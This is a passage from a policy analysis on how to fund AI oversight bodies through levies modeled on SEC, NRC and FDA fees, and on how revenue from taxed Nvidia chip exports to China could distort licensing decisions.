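The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, has the fee that would be easiest to copy. Section 31 of the Securities Exchange Act requires stock exchanges to pay the SEC a small percentage of the value of the shares sold on them. After Congress sets the agency's budget each year, the SEC works out the rate that will bring in the same amount:

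rate = (budget − fees already collected) ÷ expected sales for the rest of the year

The SEC's *Order Making Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Adjustments to Transaction Fee Rates* (2026) gives the latest figures. Congress had set a budget of $2.149 billion, the SEC had collected nothing so far, and it expected $104.12 trillion of sales:

$2.149 billion ÷ $104.12 trillion = 0.00206%, or $20.60 per $1 million

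An investor who sells $10,000 of shares would pay about 21 cents if the exchange and the broker passed the whole fee on.

The SEC's fee rate changes a lot from year to year. It was $5.10 per million in 2021 (SEC, *Fee Rate Advisory #3 for Fiscal Year 2021*, 2021) and jumped from $8 to $27.80 in May 2024 (SEC, 2024). A year later it fell to zero because the agency expected to have already collected its whole budget (SEC, 2025). The SEC has also corrected the rate within a year, cutting it from $11.00 to $5.60 in 2008 after it received newer sales figures (Federal Register, 2008).

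Late budgets cause much of this movement. Fiscal 2026 began in October 2025, but Congress did not pass the SEC's budget until February 3, 2026, and the law delays a new rate by another 60 days. The rate stayed at zero until April 4. Investors sold an estimated $151.6 trillion of shares without paying anything between September and early April, and those who sold in the next five months paid for the whole year. If the SEC could have charged everyone from the start, the rate would have been much lower:

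$2.149 billion ÷ ($151.56 trillion + $104.12 trillion) = $8.40 per $1 million

The pattern may repeat. The $20.60 rate lasts until 60 days after Congress passes a budget for fiscal 2027, according to the SEC (2026), and Congress had not passed one by the end of November. At the forecast pace of trading, that rate raises about $440 million a month, enough to cover another year's budget in about five months.

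Changes in fee revenue don't affect what the SEC can spend, because Congress sets the budget first and the fee then repays the Treasury. If trading collapses, the Treasury is repaid later, but the SEC doesn't have to lay off inspectors. This separation is the most useful feature for an AI levy to copy, since chip sales are at least as hard to forecast as share sales.

### Nuclear plants: bills by the hour and by the year

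The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must recover about 100% of its budget from the companies it regulates, except for work Congress has exempted. Its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) starts from a budget of $971.5 million and subtracts $152.6 million for exempt work. After small billing adjustments, $818.8 million remains for the industry to pay.

The NRC collects some of its fees by charging companies $337 an hour to review an application or inspect a plant, so a 10,000-hour review would cost $3.37 million. These hourly charges raise $188.2 million. The other $630.6 million, or 77% of the total, comes from annual charges that license holders pay even if they ask the NRC for nothing that year.

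An AI regulator would probably have a similar split, because a test of one company's model has an obvious customer while work on better testing methods doesn't. The NRC's exemptions also suggest that industry fees are a poor fit for research. By law, the fees don't cover university research or a nuclear science grant program, so taxpayers fund them.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's hourly rate was $318 a year earlier. The commission expected to have about 121 fewer employees in the programs it bills for, so it had fewer hours over which to spread its overheads. A new AI office with a few dozen testers and fixed costs for secure computers would have the same problem, and its first customers might get very large bills.

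In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to set deadlines for its decisions and to enforce them with caps on its service fees. The caps took effect in August 2026. If the cap on the 10,000-hour review were $3 million, the NRC would collect nothing for the last $370,000 of work, which would give managers a reason to finish sooner. The NRC expects the caps to make it more efficient and accountable. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that promotes advanced reactors, disagrees, and in its *NIA Public Comments* it asked the NRC not to cap fees for reviews that require a final safety evaluation.

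### New medicines: fees in exchange for deadlines

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has combined fees with deadlines for much longer. Congress introduced fees for reviewing new medicines in 1992, when the agency had too few reviewers and decisions often took more than two years. Companies accepted the fees in return for the FDA's promise of faster decisions. The agency now aims to decide 90% of standard applications within about ten months and 90% of urgent ones within about six. In fiscal 2026 the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million, and fees pay for roughly two thirds of the FDA's work on medicines for people.

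If an earmarked levy raises $100 million for an agency, Congress can cut the agency's tax funding by the same amount and spend that money elsewhere, leaving the agency no better off. To guard against this, the law lets the FDA collect the fees only if Congress keeps the agency's ordinary funding above a set minimum.

GAO reported in 2002 that the median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. It also found that 3.10% of drugs approved in the eight years before the fees took effect later left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3.47% of those approved in the eight years after. So few drugs left the market that a couple more or fewer withdrawals would have reversed the comparison.

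Evidence about the deadlines is more worrying. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that the FDA approved unusually many drugs in the last two months before a deadline. The odds of a later safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for these drugs as for others, with a margin of error from 1.3 to about 28. FDA staff disputed the data. A 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

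Deadlines probably did some harm, but patients also gained from getting useful drugs sooner. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster FDA approval saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 were lost to approved drugs that later left the market. On those figures the bargain was worth making, even if some rushed decisions were bad.

The balance could be different for AI. A dangerous drug mostly harms the people who take it, and the FDA can withdraw it, but a developer can't recall a dangerous open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Congress could charge developers for testing their models without promising a decision date. Developers would resist paying for a review with no end, so a reasonable compromise would be a deadline that officials could extend if tests found something alarming.

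### Funds that Congress left unspent

The Nuclear Waste Fund used a simple levy to raise money for a popular purpose. Under a 1982 law, owners of nuclear plants paid 0.1 cent for every kilowatt-hour they sold, and the government promised to start taking away their used fuel by January 31, 1998. A household that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours of nuclear power a year contributed $10. The fee raised about $750 million a year in its later years.

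In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study, over the state's objections. The Energy Department applied for a license in 2008, but the Obama administration abandoned the project in 2010 and Congress stopped paying for it. A federal appeals court ruled in 2013 that the government could not keep charging for a disposal program it no longer had, and the fee dropped to zero in May 2014. With interest, the fund now holds roughly $50 billion. Taxpayers have separately paid plant owners more than $10 billion in damages because the government never collected the fuel.

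The project failed mainly because of politics in Nevada, which no fee could have solved. But budget rules made the money harder to spend even while the project was active. Congress had to appropriate it each year, and that spending counted against the same limits as other programs. The fees were counted in another part of the budget, so they didn't offset the spending under those limits. An AI levy with a trust fund but no spending authority would risk the same problem.

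Congress created the Land and Water Conservation Fund in 1964 to buy parkland and pay for outdoor recreation. The fund received up to $900 million a year, mainly from offshore oil and gas, but Congress had to vote to release the money and almost never released all of it. By 2020 the fund had taken in roughly $40 billion, and Congress had appropriated less than half. A law passed that year kept the fund's revenue source and purpose the same but made the full $900 million available every year without another vote.

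Automatic spending wouldn't help a fund with little money coming in. The Crime Victims Fund collects federal criminal fines, which depend heavily on a few large corporate cases. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* makes $1.95 billion available from the fund but says senators remain concerned about its health. They want the Justice Department to keep reminding prosecutors that the fund exists. If Congress had funded BIS from export fines alone, the agency's income would have risen twentyfold between 2024 and 2025 and could fall just as quickly.

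### The rate an AI program would need

For a $1 billion AI program and Nvidia's data center sales at their late 2026 pace, the SEC's method gives:

$1 billion ÷ $430 billion a year = 0.23%

That adds $70 to a $30,000 chip. The rate would have to be higher if only Nvidia paid, because its figure covers worldwide sales, and an American tax wouldn't cover exports or most chips that never enter the country. But the figure also excludes AMD's chips and the chips Google and Amazon make for themselves, so a law that covered those companies could set a lower rate.

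Current budgets for oversight are far below $1 billion. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, has $11 million, and the administration wants to raise that to $28 million in fiscal 2027, according to Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*. The request for BIS is $450 million, as the House Appropriations Committee Democrats report. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, or DSIT (2025), plans to give its AI Security Institute £60 million a year until 2030, down from £66 million in 2025–26. The table shows the levy each budget would need, if £1 is worth $1.33:

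| Budget | Per year | Rate on all $430 billion | Rate if half the sales are taxable | Charge on a $30,000 chip if half are taxable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | $11 million | 0.003% | 0.005% | $1.53 |
| CAISI, 2027 request | $28 million | 0.007% | 0.013% | $3.91 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $80 million | 0.019% | 0.037% | $11 |
| BIS, fiscal 2026 | $235 million | 0.055% | 0.11% | $33 |
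| BIS, 2027 request | $450 million | 0.10% | 0.21% | $63 |
| Invented $1 billion program | $1 billion | 0.23% | 0.47% | $140 |

The hypothetical program would cost about three times the current budgets of CAISI, BIS and the British institute combined, and about 90 times CAISI's alone. CAISI could not hire enough qualified people to spend that much in the program's first year. BIS's plans suggest a more realistic pace. Kessler asked Congress to expand the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669 and raise its funding from $122 million to $301 million, and called even that a "historic step". Congress could start an AI program at $100 million and raise the budget and the rate as the agency grew.

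Forecasting errors would be larger than the SEC's. In late 2025 Nvidia's data center sales were running at about $205 billion a year. A rate based on that figure would have been 0.49% and would have raised $2.1 billion, more than twice what the program needed. A 0.23% rate would have raised less than half of what it needed if sales had fallen back to $205 billion. The agency would therefore need a reserve of about a year's budget, or the Treasury would have to absorb the difference as it does for the SEC.

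The SEC's late start would also cause more trouble with chips. If the rate were zero for the first half of the year and only half of Nvidia's sales were taxable, the second half would have to carry the whole cost:

$1 billion ÷ $107.5 billion = 0.93%

A cloud company buying $10 billion of chips could save $93 million, or 0.93%, by taking delivery a day earlier, whereas few investors would reschedule a share sale to save 0.002%. An AI law should therefore keep the previous year's rate in force while Congress debates the budget and return any surplus through a lower rate the next year.

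### Whether ordinary appropriations would do as well

All of these sums are small for the federal government, and Congress can pay them from general taxes. It seems willing to do so for export enforcement. The House bill for fiscal 2027 would give BIS the full $450 million, and the Senate draft would give it $414 million. Either would nearly double the bureau's budget without a levy.

Neither bill has become law. Federal funding was due to run out on December 11, 2026, and a lapse would be the third of the year, according to Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*. The likeliest way out was a temporary law that keeps agencies at their existing budgets, perhaps until the end of March. BIS would then go through the first half of the fiscal year at its old rate of spending:

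½ × ($450 million − $235 million) = $107.5 million less than the House bill provides

Agencies generally can't start new work under a temporary funding law unless Congress makes an exception. This is especially hard on an office that needs to hire AI specialists, because it can't promise them jobs that depend on a later vote in Congress.

CAISI is in a weaker position than BIS because no statute requires it to exist. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would put the center into law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An earlier draft from Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan would have authorized $100 million a year for three years, according to the compliance website Tech Jack Solutions. But an authorization only permits a later appropriation, so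 Congress could authorize $100 million and then provide $11 million.

A levy modeled on the SEC's fees would not solve the problem of late budgets, because the SEC, like the NRC, still needs an annual appropriation. An agency can keep working through a shutdown only if it has fee money it may spend without a new vote. In the shutdown of autumn 2025, the FDA kept reviewing drug applications with fees left over from earlier years, though it could not accept new applications that required a fee.

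Congress could go further and give an AI regulator permanent funding. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, draws its budget from the Federal Reserve, up to a limit set by law. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that this arrangement satisfies the Constitution's rule on appropriations. In 2025 the bureau's opponents in Congress cut the limit by almost half. Permanent funding protects an agency from delay and neglect, but a majority that wants to weaken the agency can still cut its funding.

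It also removes a check that the public may want. An annual budget vote gives lawmakers a chance to notice if an agency that tests AI models is wasting money or pursuing the wrong risks.

Industry funding carries risks, and the concentration of the chip market makes them worse. Nvidia would pay most of a levy on chip sales, so if the agency depended directly on the proceeds, its budget would fall whenever Nvidia's sales fell. The need for oversight would not fall at the same time, because the chips sold in earlier years would still be running. The FDA's experience suggests that companies could also gain influence over the agency they fund. Congress has to renew the FDA's drug fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its targets with the companies that pay. Those companies have leverage over the terms because the FDA would lose most of its money for drug reviews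 if the law lapsed. An AI regulator that had to renegotiate its fees with Nvidia and a few cloud companies would be in an even weaker position, since it would be bargaining with far fewer payers.

A levy that repays the Treasury avoids much of this dependence, because the companies pay for oversight while Congress decides how much the agency gets. It does little to make funding more stable, but Congress can do that without a levy by appropriating money for several years at a time. The Senate draft lets BIS keep $94 million of its budget until the money is spent. Britain's plan sets out four years of expected funding for its institute from general taxes. However, DSIT calls the figures a guide, and a flat £60 million will buy less each year as prices rise.

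## Keeping revenue out of licensing decisions

A government that collects money on every exported chip has a financial reason to approve exports, including some it should refuse on security grounds. No public evidence shows that the 25% charge changed any particular licensing decision for China. But President Trump discussed the price of H200 sales together with permission to make them, and existing safeguards do little to restrain a president.

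### How revenue distorts the choice

Suppose that Chinese buyers would take 100,000 chips if the United States charged nothing, and 2,000 fewer for every $1,000 of levy. If t is the levy in thousands of dollars, they buy 100 − 2t thousand chips, and the government collects, in millions of dollars:

revenue = t × (100 − 2t)

Revenue peaks at t = 25. An official who wanted only money would charge $25,000 per chip, sell 50,000 chips and collect $1.25 billion.

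Suppose that each chip does $40,000 of expected harm to other people, for example by helping a hostile military. The right levy is $40,000, because it stops every sale that does more harm than it is worth. Buyers then take 20,000 chips and the government collects $800 million. The revenue seeker sells 30,000 more. Those extra chips are worth $975 million more than they cost to supply but do $1.2 billion of harm, so they leave the world $225 million worse off even though the Treasury collects $450 million more.

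The revenue seeker's choice also stays the same however dangerous the chips are:

| Harm per chip | Right levy | Chips sold at the right levy | Chips the revenue seeker sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $10,000 | 80,000 | 50,000 |
| $40,000 | $40,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| $60,000 | $60,000, which amounts to a ban | None | 50,000 |

If the harm is small, a government seeking revenue charges too much, and too few chips are sold. Export controls mostly concern cases where the harm is larger. In the last row, the government would accept $3 billion of harm to collect $1.25 billion.

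Real officials care about both money and safety. An official who subtracted half of the $40,000 harm from the revenue would charge $35,000 and sell 30,000 chips, which is still 10,000 too many.

The H200 tariff has a fixed rate, so licensing officials choose only how many chips to approve. The government can expect $62.5 million in duty if they approve 10,000 chips declared at $25,000 each, and nothing if they refuse. A percentage charge also brings in more from expensive chips, which are usually the most powerful ones.

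BIS can't spend the duty, so its staff gain nothing by approving a license. Pressure to approve licenses is more likely to come from politicians who want money for the budget or credit for raising it. The best-documented example of such pressure comes from oil drilling.

### The agency that collected royalties and policed the rigs

From 1982 to 2010, the Interior Department's Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their royalties and enforced safety rules on their rigs. It brought in about $13 billion a year, according to the Department of the Interior's *Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions* (2010). On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and started the largest oil spill in American history. A month later, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency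 split into three bodies, one each for leasing, safety and revenue.

President Obama's National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling reported in January 2011 that demand for lease revenue and industry pressure had often together pushed the Minerals Management Service (MMS) toward more drilling at the expense of safety. Companies had resisted for years a rule requiring them to keep a documented system for managing safety, and MMS adopted it only after the spill. MMS dropped a proposal to make companies report more accident data after the White House budget office agreed with them that it would cost too much. The MMS budget for leasing and oversight had stayed flat or fallen for 20 years while deepwater production boomed.

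The commission wrote that MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" (quoted in Safety+Health, *Blame to go around*). Three former directors of the agency told the commission about this conflict, and a speaker at the report's presentation said it had consistently led to "revenue trumping safety" (E&E News, *Spill panel releases offshore drilling recommendations*, 2011). Some members of Congress openly valued the money. Senator Mary Landrieu of Louisiana said at a 2008 hearing, "Roads are built with these revenues" (KPBS, 2010).

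The agency's structure may have mattered less than this suggests. Carrigan, in *Reform in Real Time*, points out that the revenue staff already worked in Colorado, far from the offices that oversaw drilling in the Gulf. He puts more weight on what Congress and the public wanted. Between 1982 and 1995, MMS staff testified at 22 congressional hearings that dealt with regulation, but at only one in the next 14 years. By early 2010, more Americans told pollsters they would put energy production ahead of the environment than the reverse.

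Congress had even given up royalties to get more drilling. A 1995 law waived them on many new deepwater leases, which is an odd choice for a government that cares mainly about revenue. (The waiver did help to bring record lease sales in 1997 and 1998, and companies pay for leases up front.)

MMS also had a corruption scandal. Some employees of a royalty program accepted gifts from oil companies, and two had sexual relationships with industry contacts. But the commission's chief counsel found no evidence that ethical lapses played a role in the blowout, according to a passage quoted by Bud's Offshore Energy.

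The former directors knew the agency well, but they also had a reason to blame its design instead of their own decisions. Revenue probably weakened safety oversight, mostly through politicians who also wanted cheap fuel and jobs. Nobody knows how much safer the rigs would have been if the government had earned nothing from them.

In July 2026 the Trump administration reversed part of the breakup by merging the leasing and safety bureaus. The Department of the Interior's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, says the disaster's root causes were mainly failures by companies. But it leaves royalty collection in a separate office to avoid "any future potential conflicts of interest".

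### The dispute over selling permission

Some BIS employees, including lawyers, learned from the news in August 2025 that the government expected to receive 15% of H20 revenue, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*. Thea Kendler, who oversaw export licensing under President Biden, called the deal "a sort of quid pro quo that doesn't belong in national security". Peter Harrell, a former National Security Council official, said it created "perverse budgetary incentives" to issue harmful licenses. Other former officials wondered whether companies could now make similar deals to supply customers on the government's blacklist.

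Members of both parties objected. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, warned against a precedent that rewards the government for granting licenses. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said after Jensen Huang's testimony in December 2026 that the administration had put national security "up for sale", Cameron reports.

Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the China committee, argued that the government should ban chip sales that endanger national security instead of making money from them. In the model above, a levy is a middle option that stops only the sales that are worth less than the harm they do. But that works only if officials can estimate the harm in dollars and the revenue can compensate for some of it. If the chips helped China win a war, $800 million in revenue would do little to compensate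 for the harm.

The administration's main defense is that the chips are too old to add much risk. Trump called the H20 "obsolete", and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip (Gordon, *U.S.-China chip war*, 2025). That argument is less convincing for the H200, which Tom's Hardware describes as roughly six times as powerful as the H20. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nonetheless said in November 2026 that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

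Officials also argue that sales keep China dependent on American technology. Lutnick wanted to sell enough chips that Chinese developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack". Bessent worried that Huawei's chips would otherwise become the standard abroad. This strategy works only if China keeps buying. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a debate in China over whether to buy H200s or reject them in favor of domestic chips. Beijing's import limits suggest that supporters of domestic chips have gained influence.

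A levy also works against this strategy, because it makes American chips more expensive or less profitable to sell. Nvidia's general counsel, Timothy Teter, testified that Huang told Trump a 25% fee would make the sales unviable, according to AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026). Huang seems to have overstated the problem, since Nvidia later sold billions of dollars of chips under the tariff.

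The best defense against the accusation of selling security is probably that the sums are trivial. The $955 million in duty reportedly assessed so far is less than 0.02% of a year's federal revenue, so Trump had little budgetary reason to take a serious risk. But presidents also like to announce deals, and Trump haggled over this rate himself.

The sums could also grow. Bessent called the 15% deal a "beta test" and asked "why not expand it?" In August 2025 Trump suggested he might allow sales of a weakened Blackwell chip, and Huang has since told House members that Nvidia would pay 25% on Blackwell chips if asked. If China allowed their import, the US government would earn more from them than from the same number of H200s.

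Trump has also talked about the government buying part of Nvidia. "I thought about it," he told the *New York Post* in December 2026. Cameron cites a Semafor report that White House officials considered the idea serious, but that Trump had not yet raised it with the company.

A government stake in Nvidia would create a wider conflict of interest than the tariff does, because the government would have an interest in all of Nvidia's sales. Suppose Nvidia were worth $5 trillion and the government owned 10%. A safety rule that lowered the share price by 2% would cost the government $10 billion on paper, more than ten times the tariff revenue reported so far. Senator Sanders's plan for the government to own half of the large AI companies would raise the same problem on a larger scale, even though it gives the government's board members safety duties.

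### Whether money has changed a decision

To show that revenue changed a decision, critics would need evidence that officials approved a sale they would otherwise have refused. Strong evidence would be a memo that listed the expected duty among the reasons for approval, or a case in which security staff recommended refusal and their superiors overruled them after the company agreed to pay. Researchers could also check whether BIS approves taxed chips more readily than equally powerful untaxed ones, but the tariff covers so few products that they would have little to compare.

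No public evidence shows that the prospect of revenue has influenced a licensing decision. The timing suggests it didn't for Nvidia's H20 chip, because the administration said in July 2025 that it would allow sales to China, about a month before it announced that it would take 15% of the revenue. Ray Wang, a chip analyst at the Futurum Group, told Gordon that the share looked like an add-on to a trade truce with China. Nvidia then refused to pay the share and still shipped some H20s.

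The H200 is a more suspicious case. Trump met Huang at the White House on December 3, 2025, and five days later announced the sales and the 25% rate together, according to Evans. The administration wanted more money for the Treasury, but Trump also wanted good relations with Xi Jinping, and Nvidia had lobbied for access to China. It isn't known whether Trump would have allowed the sales without charging anything.

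BIS's later decisions suggest that it wasn't only seeking revenue. It approved only about a quarter of the chips that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell. If the other 2.5 million had been declared at $25,000 each and China had let them in, the duty on them would have been about $15.8 billion. Nvidia told ABC News that the review took more than half a year and that the approvals had strict conditions. But we can't tell from this evidence whether revenue influenced the January rule that made approvals possible.

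Another concern is that the Chinese buyers may have helped shape those conditions. Teter testified that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, asked him to help work out the license terms. Teter sent a draft to ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and other Chinese customers and asked whether they could comply. He combined their proposed changes and passed them on to American officials. Evans reports that Teter also joined a call with US agencies about which conditions the buyers would accept.

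Representative Ro Khanna asked Teter about a reported Nvidia proposal to require buyers to run some checks on their own customers only for purchases of $1 billion or more. At $25,000 a chip, that threshold would be 40,000 chips, so the 4,000 approved for BYD would have fallen far below it. Teter could not recall the final threshold. He said more detailed checks on smaller users might have led cloud companies to reject the terms.

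Teter also knew of no visits by Nvidia to confirm that approved customers in China were the ones using the chips. In a statement that the Select Committee on the CCP released with the transcript, the Republican chairmen of the two House committees criticized Nvidia for helping Chinese firms "negotiate the security conditions".

Regulators often ask companies what they can comply with, and terms that every buyer rejects amount to a ban. But a government that collects 25% has its own reason to prefer terms that buyers will accept. Nothing in the published testimony shows that officials weakened a condition to protect revenue. Investigators could check by comparing the draft that Teter sent out with the final licenses and asking officials to explain each change.

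### Separate offices

The H200 arrangement already separates collection from licensing, which protects licensing staff from revenue targets, but the president is in charge of both BIS and the customs agency. The watchdog group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility objected to the MMS breakup on similar grounds in *Why the Breakup of MMS Won't Work*, arguing that the Interior Department was itself part of the problem.

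The commission also thought Salazar's plan did not do enough to protect safety from the pressure to raise revenue. It recommended an independent safety agency within the department, led by a technically qualified director serving a term of five or six years. It also wanted industry fees to fund the regulators, so that they would depend less on Congress.

A fixed term would make it easier for the head of BIS to refuse a sale that the president wanted, but only if the president could not dismiss the official early. A drawback is that export licenses are part of foreign policy, and voters can't remove an appointed official who handles them badly.

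### A ban on counting the money

Congress allowed spectrum auctions in 1993 but limited how expected revenue could influence the Federal Communications Commission. When the commission decides how a band of frequencies will be used, it may not base its judgment of the public interest on expected auction revenue. It can't, for instance, choose mobile phones over Wi-Fi because only phone companies would pay for the band. When it sets payment schedules, expected revenue may be a factor, but not the only or main one.

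The law still lets the commission consider consumer demand. Bidders usually pay most for frequencies that consumers want to use, so officials who wanted revenue could cite demand to justify a choice they made for the money. The rule also doesn't bind Congress, which has ordered auctions to raise money, including in its budget law of July 2025.

A similar law for chips could forbid officials from considering expected payments when they decide whether an export is safe. It would have to cover the president as well as BIS. Companies are unlikely to enforce it through lawsuits, because they can't easily challenge BIS in court and those that receive licenses have little reason to complain. Congress could instead have an inspector general read a sample of the licensing files each year and report any that mention revenue.

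### Fees that don't depend on the answer

If an applicant owes the same fee whether officials approve or refuse, the government gains no revenue by approving. This arrangement works well for fees that cover the cost of a review. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, bills applicants for the hours its staff work.

It works badly for large levies. Suppose that an H200 costs $8,000 to make and sells for $25,000, and that Nvidia must pay $6,250 per chip when it applies, with no refund. With a 26% chance of approval, it can expect:

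0.26 × $17,000 = $4,420 per chip

This is less than the fee, so Nvidia would apply only if it were confident of approval. Officials who wanted the money would then have a reason to reassure applicants in advance. Even small fees can have this effect if an agency depends on companies applying again.

### Published reasons

The public learned details of the H200 approvals only because a committee chairman released them. Each quarter, BIS could publish how many chips it had approved and refused, who the buyers were, how much duty it expected, and whether the defense, state and energy departments had agreed. That would help answer Jeannette Chu, a former BIS adviser, who asked Export Compliance Daily how the administration would ensure that officials still judged licenses "on the basis of facts and merit".

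BIS would have to leave intelligence and trade secrets out of its explanations, and officials can always write a respectable justification for a decision they made to raise revenue. Data on approvals and objections would be harder to explain away. If approvals kept rising just before budget deadlines, or if the departments that don't deal with revenue kept objecting, Congress would know which decisions to investigate.

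### Limits set before prices

A government can also decide how many chips it is safe to sell before anyone discusses what to charge. In the model, suppose security officials set a limit of 20,000 chips. The government can then collect at most $800 million, by charging $40,000 per chip, which is also the right levy. A lower charge would bring in less money without selling any more chips.

The pressure would then shift to the limit, because raising it to 50,000 would let the government collect another $450 million. The January 2026 rule has a limit of this kind, but it rises with Nvidia's US sales, regardless of how dangerous the chips might be in China.

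Congress could write a fixed limit on chip sales into law and let BIS lower it immediately if new evidence showed that the chips were more dangerous than expected. The law could require BIS to publish a security assessment and wait a year before raising the limit. This would delay sales even when officials had good reasons to allow more of them, such as when newer chips had made the H200 unimportant. But a president who wanted to trade a higher limit for a payment would also have to wait the year, which would give Congress time to object.
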